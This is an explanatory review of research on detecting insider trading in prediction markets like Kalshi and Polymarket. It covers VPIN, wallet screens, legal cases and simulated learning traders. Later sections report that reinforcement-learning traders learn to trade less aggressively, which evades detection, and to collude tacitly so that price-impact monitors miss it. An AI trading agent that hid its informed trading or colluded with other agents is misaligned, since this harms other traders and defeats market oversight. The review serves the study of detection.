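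A maker who holds to settlement can profit from customers who pay too much, even if the spread is narrow. In single-name markets, customers bought YES in 61% of the contracts they traded, but only about a third of contracts settled at YES. YES contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time. On average, YES was priced 4.5 percentage points above its payout rate in single-name markets, compared with 0.2 points in broad-based markets. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) also reports a favourite–longshot bias on Kalshi, meaning that bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes.

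Bartlett and O'Hara summarise the maker's position in a break-even condition:

*s* + (1 − *α*)*σ* ≥ *αℓ*

Here *s* is what the maker earns from the spread on each contract, *α* is the share of trading that is informed, *ℓ* is her loss on a contract sold to an informed trader, and *σ* is the average amount other customers overpay.

Suppose YES costs 50 cents and 20% of buyers know that the event will happen. The maker loses 50 cents on each contract she sells to those informed buyers, or 10 cents per contract across all buyers. If nobody overpaid, she would have to charge 10 cents above the midpoint to break even, which matches the 20-cent spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model (10 cents on each side). On Kalshi, the average charge above the midpoint is only about 3 cents, enough to break even if 6% of buyers are informed. If uninformed buyers overpaid by another 4.5 cents, she could break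 even with about 14% informed, and with 8.75 cents, 20%.

The maker's profits from careless customers therefore weaken the spread as a signal. If a contract attracts enough overconfident amateurs alongside the insiders, she can keep her bid and ask prices close together even while losing heavily to the insiders.

Other traders could try to capture this subsidy by selling YES in every single-name market, which should eventually push the price of YES down. In the Kalshi data, this strategy would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But its profits varied more than three times as much from market to market. The fifth of markets where it did worst all settled at YES, as we would expect if the buyers were informed. Makers who also buy YES from mistaken sellers have some protection against those losses.

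### The Bezos market and two others

The contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl shows how market makers can profit even when someone has inside information. Trading opened on 3 February 2026 at 62 cents, and speculation soon pushed the price to 95. It fell to around 40 on 4 February as traders bought NO, which fits the report that his stepson's fraternity brothers were trading on the family's plans. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that market makers still earned $29,274. Customers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents, all of which became worthless. The makers' gains on those contracts exceeded their losses on 370,000 NO contracts.

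Kalshi listed a similar contract on the actor Mark Wahlberg. It opened at about 77 cents, stayed near that price until the day of the game, and then collapsed when traders realised that he wasn't there. Makers earned $1.18 million on it. Neither man attended, but only the Bezos price fell days before the public could have known. That timing was a better clue than the spread or the makers' profits, although the Bezos price had earlier jumped to 95 cents, a large move in the wrong direction.

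Makers lost much more in a market where the informed traders may have had no secret. On 20 January 2026, Kalshi customers were betting on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in an earnings interview. Its co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES jumped. But the rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". Over the next 40 minutes, traders bought 210,000 NO contracts and 71,000 YES contracts, and the price of YES fell from about 90 cents to below 40. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview.

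Anyone could have listened to the interview and read the rules. An AI agent that checked a live transcript against the contract's wording would produce the same one-sided order flow and falling price as an agent that had a leaked script.

### One-sided order flow as a live warning

Makers want to detect informed traders while they can still withdraw their offers. VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading) is meant to help. It measures how one-sided recent trading has been, rather than estimating a probability as PIN does.

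Bartlett and O'Hara divide each market's trades into successive blocks of $500. If customers spend $400 on YES and $100 on NO within a block, its imbalance is $300 out of $500, or 0.6. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 20 blocks:

VPIN = average of |*B* − *S*| / (*B* + *S*)

where *B* and *S* are the dollars spent on YES and NO. A value of 0 means that trading was perfectly balanced in every block, and 1 means that all trades within each block were in the same direction. Because the formula drops the sign, VPIN can suggest that somebody is informed but not which answer they know.

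The measure fails when the outcome becomes obvious. Once a candidate has clearly won, almost everyone buys YES and VPIN rises towards 1 without any private information. Across all prices, single-name contracts settled at YES 36% of the time when VPIN was in its lowest fifth and 95% of the time when it was in its highest. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore use only blocks with an average price between 30 and 70 cents, where the share ranged from 24% to 30%. This removes most of the problem, but it also means the measure can't flag an insider who trades when the price is already near 0 or 100 cents.

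In single-name markets within that price range, makers earned an average of $41 on the next block when VPIN was in its lowest fifth and lost an average of $12 when it was in its highest. Their chance of losing money on the block rose from 43% to 52%, and it reached 59% when VPIN was above 0.94. In broad-based markets, the loss rate was about 50% at every level of VPIN. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that one-sided trading in a Bitcoin contract mostly follows the recent Bitcoin price, which can reverse before settlement.

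A high reading is still weak evidence about a single contract. In the top fifth of readings, single-name contracts settled at YES 35.9% of the time after mostly YES buying and 22.0% of the time after mostly NO buying. The direction of trading was informative on average, but nearly two thirds of the contracts with mostly YES buying settled at NO. The 32,151 blocks also come from only 534 markets, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. In a test that allows for this, the link between direction and outcome is just within the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.04).

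### Does VPIN measure anything new?

Maureen O'Hara also developed VPIN with David Easley and Marcos López de Prado after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices. They reported that VPIN for S&P 500 futures had reached a record high just before the crash, and that high values predicted volatility. Economists have argued about VPIN for more than a decade.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it. They also argued that VPIN predicted volatility mainly because it was mechanically tied to how heavily people were trading. One version of VPIN estimates the balance of buys and sells from the size of price changes, so it treats a large price move as one-sided trading. Volatile periods tend to last, so a measure built from large price moves will predict more of them, whether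 or not any traders are informed.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied that an earlier draft attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". The published rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), added that independent research refuted the claim that VPIN doesn't work.

Andersen and Bondarenko replied in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that this research had not compared VPIN with simpler predictors. One of the studies found that volatility was above average in 93% of cases after VPIN entered its top 1%. When Andersen and Bondarenko used current volatility as the predictor for S&P 500 futures, above-average volatility followed every reading in the top 5%. VPIN added no predictive power once they controlled for volume and volatility, so the critics have the stronger case on predicting volatility.

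The Kalshi study avoids much of this criticism. Kalshi records the direction of every trade, so Bartlett and O'Hara don't have to guess it from prices. They divide trades into blocks of equal dollar volume and predict makers' losses rather than volatility. In their main estimate, a 0.1 rise in VPIN reduces the maker's profit on the next $500 block by about $14, and controlling for volatility barely changes this. When they narrow the price range to between 40 and 60 cents, the chance of a loss still rises with VPIN, but the fall in average profit is no longer statistically significant.

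### Mixed evidence from Polymarket

Studies of Polymarket give less reason for confidence, partly because it is hard to tell whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found that trade directions inferred from Polymarket's public order-book feed are mostly noise, because the feed shows only which side of the book changed. The direction is available from the blockchain on which Polymarket settles its trades.

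In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) used those blockchain records to test the tick rule, a common method that labels a trade a buy if the price has just risen and a sell if it has just fallen. The rule labeled 49.8% of 202 million trades correctly, no better than chance. Any lambda or VPIN estimate that depends on these labels could be badly wrong.

This is a concern for Tsang and Yang, who used the tick rule to study Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. Qin and Yang's test of the rule excluded markets with several linked candidates, such as this one, and the rule was more accurate, at about 69%, in a sample of heavily traded markets. It may therefore have worked better on the Trump contract than its overall record suggests.

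Tsang and Yang's price results don't depend on the rule. Trump's price rose by about 11 cents after his debate with Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. It rose by a similar amount after the assassination attempt on Trump and stayed there. Both events were public, so a lasting price move doesn't show that anyone had private information. Tsang and Yang's estimate of lambda fell after the assassination attempt, even though the news permanently changed the price.

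Lambda also depends heavily on trading volume. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026), lambda fell from about 0.518 in the early months of the presidential market to 0.01 by October 2024, as volume grew. Hidden knowledge is unlikely to have fallen fiftyfold too, so an observer would have to compare a contract with others of similar volume before treating its price impact as suspicious.

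Almost all price impact on Kalshi was lasting, but Qin and Yang found that a median of about 45% was lasting on Polymarket. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Qin and Yang analysed individual trades, while the Kalshi figure used five-minute intervals. VPIN was also less useful in Qin and Yang's data, because its median value in political markets was 0.996, so close to the maximum that it could hardly distinguish one market from another. Bartlett and O'Hara had the same problem on Kalshi when they tried the usual rule for choosing block sizes, because it made blocks so small that a single trade often filled one. A monitor would have to choose block sizes carefully for each platform.

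Qin and Yang also checked directly whether trades that looked informed were right. The first large trades in a market, of at least $100, predicted the outcome 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more larger-than-usual trades in the same direction did no better than the average trade. This does not rule out a few very well-informed traders, because thousands of ordinary large bets could mask their successes. Finding them would require following the same account across many markets, which is possible with Polymarket's records.

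## Can records of individual accounts show what prices do not?

Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which account placed each one. Each account is a wallet, identified by a string of letters and digits, that can hold money and trade without a name attached. Prices and order flow combine everybody's trades, but researchers can use these records to find individual wallets that bet suspiciously well before military strikes and product launches. The records don't show who owns those wallets, and many of the wallets flagged this way may belong to people who had no hidden knowledge.

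### Screens for suspicious bets

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event but not others. They used five signals: the bet's size relative to other traders' bets, its size relative to the wallet's usual bets, its profitability, how shortly before the event the wallet traded, and how consistently the wallet bet on one side.

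One example is a wallet called Magamyman, which bet that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. It placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. Six newly created wallets made about $1.2 million on that strike.

The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the anomalous profit at about $143 million. They say this is almost certainly a lower bound, partly because the screen excludes positions below $500. But the profit averages only about $680 per flagged pair, and there are more than four flagged pairs for every wallet in the study, so few of them can resemble the Iran bets.

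Many of these traders may also have had no secret information. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts counts people who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election as having non-public information. They were informed traders, but anyone with the same skill could have built such a model.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit group, looked for a narrower pattern. Its report *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) covers 12,355 wallets that placed 78,496 longshot bets, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. It labels 556 of these wallets "Orcas", its term for the most likely insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshots. The group found 152 Orcas in military markets, where together they won more than $8 million.

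A third screen flags accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped. The account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. Gomez-Cram and colleagues used this screen in a working paper, reviewed in Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), and flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts.

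### Winning is part of the definition

All these screens use profits or wins to choose accounts, so the accounts' success can't confirm that the screens work. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, but only wallets that win can be Orcas. If contracts at 30 cents have a 30% chance of paying out, a wallet that bets on four unrelated ones has about an 8% chance of winning at least three by luck. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that the flagged accounts' net buying predicted outcomes, but this follows partly from requiring those accounts to have made a profit.

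Evidence that isn't part of the definition of an Orca is more useful. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that more than half of Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. In an earlier analysis, the Collective found that 52% of all longshot bets on military markets won, although accurate prices would imply 35% at most. That figure includes losing wallets, so it is better evidence that somebody had hidden knowledge. But many of the bets were on the same few events, so they are less informative than their number suggests.

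Bossaerts and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of LMSR markets by identifying informed traders from behaviour alone, so they could use profits as a separate check. That check is harder to apply on Polymarket, where a trader's profit also depends on who takes the other side.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues also tested whether an account's profits could be luck. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times, keeping the same events, bet sizes and timing but randomly choosing whether the account bought or sold in each event. They classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat 95% of the replays, and about 3% of accounts passed. When they split the events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that passed on one set also passed on the other, compared with roughly 10% in studies of mutual fund managers.

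This test can't detect someone with a single secret. Half of the replays of a one-event history choose the same side as the real trader, so even a perfect bet beats only the other half. An account needs at least five events, all called correctly, to pass at the 95% level, and the researchers required ten for their main analysis. Passing also doesn't show that the trader had private information. Nechepurenko points out that a sports bettor who reacts quickly to injury news would pass just as an official with classified documents would.

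Profit alone is an even weaker sign of hidden knowledge. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' performance. They also found that successful traders mostly used limit orders.

Other traders can also copy an insider. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Orcas bet first and high-volume traders and partly automated wallets followed. An AI agent that copied the Orcas would look well informed, though it had only read the public record. Publishing trades can also give insiders a reason to randomise them, as in Huddart and colleagues' model.

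### Did the price move before the news?

To judge whether a bet was suspiciously early, an observer has to know when the news became public. *ForesightFlow* uses that moment to calculate a leakage score, the fraction of a contract's total price move that came before the news:

leakage score = (price at the news − opening price) / (settlement value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents by the time the news appears and settles at $1, half of the move came before the news, so the score is 0.5. If the price moves only after the news, the score is zero.

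Small price moves can produce high scores. A contract that opens at 94 cents and reaches 99.6 before the news scores 0.93, although its price rose less than 6 cents. *ForesightFlow* therefore excludes contracts that open below 10 cents or above 90.

The timing of the news is harder to determine. In a test on 725 contracts about political, regulatory and corporate events, positive scores were less common than in a comparison group of mostly sports contracts, where leaks seemed less likely. The test had no data on when the news broke, so it used the price 24 hours before settlement instead. By then the news about many political events was already out.

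Most documented insider cases also involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, which the original score doesn't cover. A later version measures the price just before the event. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) applied it to 18 markets on the conflict with Iran, but only one had all the necessary data. That contract, on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April, opened at 25 cents and had a leakage score of 0.11. After a rescue mission entered Iran on 3 April, the price fell to 0.2 cents because traders thought the mission didn't count, but the contract settled at YES. Traders who bought YES at those prices may simply have read the rules differently.

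Account records can show whether a high score deserves suspicion. One contract, on whether the Epstein files would name the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak, had a leakage score of 0.57. A single wallet accounted for 93% of the YES buying before the news. But the wallet had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022, so *ForesightFlow* judged it more likely to belong to a professional trader than an insider.

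### Most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when insiders are rare. Suppose 100 of 50,000 wallets belong to insiders, and a screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 insiders and 499 other wallets, so about 15% of its flags are correct. The table shows how that share changes with the number of insiders and the rate of false alarms.

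| Insiders among 50,000 wallets | Others wrongly flagged | Insiders caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 499 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 490 | 65% |

With 100 insiders, the odds that a randomly chosen wallet belongs to one are 1 to 499. The screen is 90 times as likely to flag an insider as anyone else, so a flag multiplies those odds by 90. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an insider would require evidence that multiplies the original odds by about 10,000.

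A second check can provide this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 insiders and only 5 false alarms. But the usual warning signs tend to be wrong about the same accounts. Someone who joins Polymarket because a war is in the headlines, wins one bet and never returns has a new account, a short history and a profit. Nechepurenko lists other innocent accounts that fit the rule for one-off insiders, including accounts that people open for each event to collect promotional rewards, and bots run for a single event.

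A list on which 15% of the names are right could still save investigators a great deal of time, but it would be a poor reason to freeze the money of everyone on it.

### Checking the screens against legal cases

Nobody has measured these error rates for the Polymarket screens, because that requires knowing which accounts belonged to insiders. The closest thing to a test is the case of Gannon Van Dyke, an American Special Forces soldier. Prosecutors say he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. They accuse him of winning $400,000 by betting on Maduro's removal (Cohen, 2026, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*). He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*).

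Gomez-Cram and colleagues' rule for one-off insiders picked out an account that opened a week before the raid and made $409,882. The indictment puts Van Dyke's profit at about $409,881. Nechepurenko notes the match but does not claim that the account was Van Dyke's, because no public document links him to it.

Even if it was, the case is a weak test of the rule. Gomez-Cram and colleagues used the Maduro bets to motivate the rule before they applied it more widely, so we would expect it to fit them. One success is also little evidence that the rule is right about the nearly 2,000 other accounts.

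Identifying the trader required evidence from outside the market. In January, NPR (2026) reported that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis could not identify the owner of a suspicious Maduro account, though it could see that the owner was cashing out through American exchanges. Mitts says that the soldier used a personal email address and was easy to trace, but calls the case an exception. The money trail often ends at a company that holds funds for thousands of customers, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective says that identifying one of them requires a subpoena.

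Other cases are at different stages:

- ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports charges over Polymarket bets on what people were searching for. The engineer asked a court to dismiss them in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).
- A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients, according to Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*.
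- Mitts and Ofir mention an Israeli indictment of a civilian and a military reservist, and modest fines for a video editor and a political candidate.
- In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026).

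Exchanges also refer traders to the authorities. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes one such group. But a referral is only an accusation, and if a screen like these prompted it, it can't independently confirm that the screen works.

Cases that come to light another way, such as through a colleague's report, are more useful because they can show which insiders a screen misses, but there are few of them. *ForesightFlow* estimates that the public record contains only 10 to 30 high-confidence cases in the categories it studies. Measuring false alarms requires accounts known to be innocent, which legal cases don't supply. Researchers could roughly estimate the false alarm rate by running a screen on weather contracts, where almost nobody has inside information, so nearly every flag would be a mistake.

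### From an account to an AI agent

An account record is even harder to interpret when an AI agent does the trading. One operator can run many agents, and one agent can trade through several accounts. The trades alone don't show whether the six new wallets that bet on the Iran strike belonged to six people or to one. Nechepurenko lists coordination across markets as a problem that no current method directly addresses.

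Similar trading doesn't prove coordination either, since agents that run on the same model may react to the same news in the same way. Sharing a model also makes false alarms come in batches. If 500 of the innocent wallets in the earlier example use the same agent, and its ordinary strategy happens to fit the screen's profile, the screen flags all 500, roughly doubling the number of false alarms.

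Exchanges can check some facts about human traders in advance. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* that Kalshi now checks employment for selected markets. An AI agent has no employer, so the comparable check is which files, databases and messages it can read.

An AI agent's operator may be able to establish precisely what information the agent had access to before it traded. Software can record every document the agent opened, every instruction it received and every order it placed, with the times. If the log shows that the agent opened a confidential memo a minute before it bought, an investigator knows that it had access to the information. With a human suspect, investigators have to piece this together from phone records, emails and interviews.

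The operator can also rerun the agent with and without the memo while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with a person. If the agent buys in 90 of 100 reruns with the memo and in 15 of 100 without it, the memo clearly influenced the trade. This directly tests whether the agent's orders depend on hidden information, whereas spreads, price impact and account histories can only suggest it.

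Such a test needs the same version of the model, the original market data and a complete log, and outsiders would need the operator's cooperation or a legal order to get them. If the model learned the information during training, the log of its inputs won't show where the knowledge came from, and there is no memo to remove. If the log shows only that the operator told the agent to buy, without giving a reason, any hidden knowledge probably belonged to the operator.

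## Do reinforcement-learning traders learn to hide, and can an observer detect them?

In a simulated market, researchers decide what each trader knows, so they know who is informed. Several groups have used such markets to train trading programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn the most. Programs with private information often learn to place smaller orders than they could, which makes them harder to detect, although nobody tells them to hide. Market makers trained the same way can charge wide spreads even when no customer is informed.

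Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, stores an estimate of what each action earns in each situation. After every trade, the program updates its estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × latest profit

Here *w* is the weight on the latest result. Suppose a program estimates that buying 100 contracts when the price is 5 cents too low will earn $4. If the trade earns $6 and *w* is 0.1, the estimate rises to $4.20. When an action also affects later profits, the program adds an estimate of those to the latest profit. Early in training it often acts at random, which lets it find better actions. Later it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

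### Learning Kyle's strategy from experience

Kyle's insider knows how much noise trading to expect and how far his orders will move the price. Das (2005), in *Learning to Trade with Insider Information*, asked whether a program could learn to trade as well as this insider without these numbers. Das gave the program the asset's value and four rounds of trading in each game. It traded at random in the first 50 games, then used the results to estimate how its orders moved the price and how much profit remained for later rounds. Over 40,000 games, its orders slowly approached those of Kyle's insider.

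Das also tried a simpler program that treated every round except the last the same way. It needed much less data and its profits rose sooner, but it settled on a suboptimal strategy. From the 20,000th game onwards, the slower program earned more.

Das built into both programs two facts that Kyle had proved: the price moves in proportion to the order, and later profits depend on the square of the remaining pricing error. The market maker followed Kyle's pricing rule throughout and never learned. The experiment therefore shows that a program can fill in the missing numbers in a known strategy, which is easier than discovering the strategy. A program could practise on thousands of secrets in a simulator before it trades, which a human insider with one secret can't do.

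### Trading less when the advantage is largest

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to trade in *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, a student project at MIT. The network had a good estimate of an asset's value but no knowledge of Kyle's formulas. At each step it could buy or sell 100 or 200 units, or do nothing. It traded against a market maker that followed a fixed rule, raising its price after net buying and lowering it after net selling. The network became profitable over 3,000 games, and prices ended closer to the asset's true value.

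The trained program did not place its largest orders when the price was furthest from its estimate. Liu and colleagues call this hiding and compare the program to Kyle's insider. But Kyle's insider trades in proportion to the pricing error, so his orders are largest when his advantage is greatest. He holds back only in the sense that he trades less than someone who ignores price impact would.

The market maker in this experiment also never estimated the chance that an insider was present, so the program had no suspicion to avoid. The program may have learned to hold back because large orders moved the price against it. Or very large pricing errors may have been too rare in training for it to learn how to respond to them well. The project does not report a test that would separate these explanations, such as retraining the program against a market maker that does not adjust its prices in response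 to orders.

### A classifier that did no better than chance

Liu and colleagues then tested whether an observer could detect informed trading in a different market, with two market makers that also learned. In some games the trader had an estimate of the asset's true value, and in others it had an estimate of an unrelated value drawn from the same distribution, so it was just as confident but had no real information. A second neural network, the classifier, had to distinguish the two kinds of game using only public quotes. Its inputs were the spread, the midpoint, recent price changes and how much the makers offered to trade at each price.

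The classifier was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy didn't improve when the students removed the informed trader instead of misinforming it. The students conclude that private information becomes part of the price, but that an observer can't infer its presence from public quotes.

That conclusion is too strong, because one classifier's failure does not prove that the quotes contain no evidence. The classifier may have had too few examples or the wrong summary of the data, and the project doesn't report whether the classifier could detect an informed trader in an easier case. Even a small edge over chance would matter, because evidence accumulates over repeated rounds. In Kyle's one-round model, the variance test at its best correctly identifies whether an insider is present only about 58% of the time, but about 20 independent rounds are enough to reach odds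 of 20 to 1.

Liu and colleagues also found that the price tended to follow the informed trader's estimate, so it should have moved differently in games without that trader. They suggest that the makers narrowed their spreads when the trader was absent, which kept the quotes looking similar. But the classifier had the spread as an input, so a narrower one would have been a clue. Their description of the second test is also ambiguous, because they write that the trader's orders were set to zero "in all episodes". If that included the games labelled as informed, both groups were identical and no classifier could have beaten chance.

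The classifier also was not given the direction of each order or the asset's settlement value. Without knowing which orders were buys and which were sells, it could not check whether somebody was trading on top of the usual noise. The settlement value would have helped because, if the price follows the trader's estimate, it should end closer to that value when the estimate is genuine. The experiment is a reason to distrust detectors that rely on quotes alone, but it provides little evidence about detectors that use orders and settlement values.

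### Informed programs that learn not to compete

Insiders who share the same information should find it hard to hide, because each trades aggressively before the others can use it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that learning programs may hold back instead. Each period, two programs are told the exact value of a new asset and choose how much to trade. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker, and investors who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, regardless of news about the asset.

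Suppose a share priced at $100 is worth $115, and price impact is fixed. Two competing trading programs would push the price up by $10 in total. As a cartel, they would trade a quarter less, push it up by only $7.50, and each earn 12.5% more. When there was little noise trading, the reinforcement-learning programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, roughly three quarters of the possible gain. They exchanged no messages, and each tried only to increase its own profit.

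Dou and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. One is a price trigger, which the programs learned when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news. Each program could see the previous period's price and asset value. After an unusually large price movement, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, the programs traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced both programs' profits.

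To test this, the researchers forced one of the two trained programs to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers retrained the programs without access to the previous price, the extra profits disappeared.

An observer might be able to look for the trigger. A price disturbance equal to 0.25% of a program's normal order caused no reaction on average, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all caused reactions of similar size. Informed traders who suddenly trade more aggressively in a new asset because the last asset's price was unusual may be following a rule like this. To detect this, the observer would need records from many assets and a good estimate of how the price normally responds to news.

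The other mechanism is a learning bias that both programs share, and it doesn't require them to react to each other. When there is a lot of noise trading, a large order can lose money because noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price. The program then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. After a lucky result, it keeps placing large orders, and later results bring its estimate back down. Because only the estimates that are too low persist, both programs end up placing small orders.

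When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in this setting, the other did not respond. The extra profits became much smaller when the researchers set *w* close to zero, which kept any single result from changing an estimate much.

When few investors ignored the news, the setting closest to Kyle's original market, the learning bias appeared at every level of noise. In this setting, an observer who knew the noise level would need about 20 independent rounds to detect a cartel, compared with 7 for two competing insiders. Programs that learn to hold back can therefore be nearly as hard to detect as a single insider.

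Dou and colleagues report that collusion makes prices less informative, increases pricing errors and reduces liquidity. They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders place an extra order, so lower liquidity here doesn't mean a wider spread. Price impact hardly changes. With their main settings, their pricing formula gives a Kyle's lambda of about 0.002 whether the programs compete or collude, so an observer who watched only price impact would miss the collusion.

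Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement and the abstract of Dou and colleagues' study rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would by competing when any of them could gain briefly by trading harder at the others' expense. Brown's objection is most persuasive for the learning bias, where neither program responds to the other, but prices still reveal less of what the programs know, whatever the behaviour is called.

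How far these results apply to real AI agents is less clear. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. Each secret lasted only one period, so the programs never had to decide whether to trade on it now or later. In the main experiments, both programs used the same learning method and settings, which made collusion easier, but they still colluded when their values of *w* differed. Dou and colleagues note that real trading systems may become similar because firms build them on similar underlying models.

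### Market makers that learn to charge too much

Market makers that learn create a different problem for an observer, because much of their spread can be unrelated to informed trading. In the main experiment by Colliard and colleagues, an asset was worth either 0 or 4, with an average of 2. Each customer valued it at its true worth plus a random personal amount, so customers were more likely to buy when it was worth 4. The break-even ask was 2.68, but the two market-making programs charged an average of 4.97.

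The programs stopped cutting prices because their profits were too noisy to show that a cut would help. When both charged 5, each earned an average of 0.30 per customer. A program that cut its price to 4.90 would have won every sale and earned an average of 0.59. But its profit from one customer typically varied by about 1.34 around that average, and it tried each price at random only about 90 times. Over 90 trials, luck would typically shift its average profit by about 0.14, about half the 0.29 gain from cutting the price.

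*AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, an HEC Paris summary by the same researchers, estimates that the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly. The table compares the programs' spreads with those in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where market makers break even.

| Change in the market | Break-even spread | Spread the programs learned |
|---|---|---|
| No customer is informed | Zero | Still wide |
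| Customers' personal valuations vary more | Narrows | Widens |
| More than two makers compete | Stays the same | Narrows gradually |
| The smallest price step falls from 1 to 0.1 | Narrows | Widens |
| A second customer arrives before the asset pays out | Narrows on average | Widens on average |

The result in the last row also affects price impact. When the first customer bought, the programs raised the price for the second by more than the purchase justified, and when the first customer did not buy, the programs lowered it by too little. Someone who measured price impact from purchases alone would therefore overestimate how much information the purchases contained.

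Other experiments suggest that these markups are not inevitable. The two makers in the MIT project largely failed to earn significant profits against the informed trader, and they showed no sign of colluding. Their spreads widened mainly when a maker had bought or sold far more than usual, which is another way spreads can widen without hidden knowledge. However, the profit result comes from a single test game, so it is weaker evidence than the markup result, which comes from 1,000 repetitions.

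Informed trading may not hurt market makers more as it becomes more common. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) trained several competing makers that had different amounts of information about an asset's changing value. Informed orders did the most damage when few traders were informed, because they caused losses but did little to correct the price. As the share of informed traders rose, the makers' profits tended to rise, though unevenly. The researchers attribute the increase to more accurate prices.

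This differs from Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which a larger informed share always widens the maker's opening spread. In a market like Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin's, competing makers might be able to keep spreads narrow despite a lot of informed trading. That is an inference from the makers' profits, which do not directly show how spreads change.

### Separating hidden knowledge from the markup

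In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a 20-cent spread on a 50-cent contract means that the market maker thinks 20% of her customers are informed. Learning by either traders or market makers weakens this link between the spread and the share of informed customers. Informed programs that hold back cost market makers less, so the spread can stay narrow even when someone has valuable information. Market-making programs add a markup that depends on how noisy their profits were in training, which can widen the spread even if no one has such information.

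A sudden rise in the spread is still better evidence of informed trading than the spread's level, but it can have other causes. Colliard and colleagues expect the programs to raise their prices quickly after any change that makes trading less profitable.

After settlement, an observer can separate the markup from the cost of informed trading by checking how much the makers kept. The formulas for Colliard and colleagues' main market imply that when customers pay 4.97, the asset is worth 2.90 on average. The makers charge 2.97 above the asset's usual average value of 2, keeping 2.07 as profit and losing the other 0.90 to adverse selection. The same calculation works for contracts that pay $1 or nothing, but it takes many contracts to average out luck. On Kalshi, makers would also profit from customers who overpay, which would hide some of the makers' losses to informed traders.

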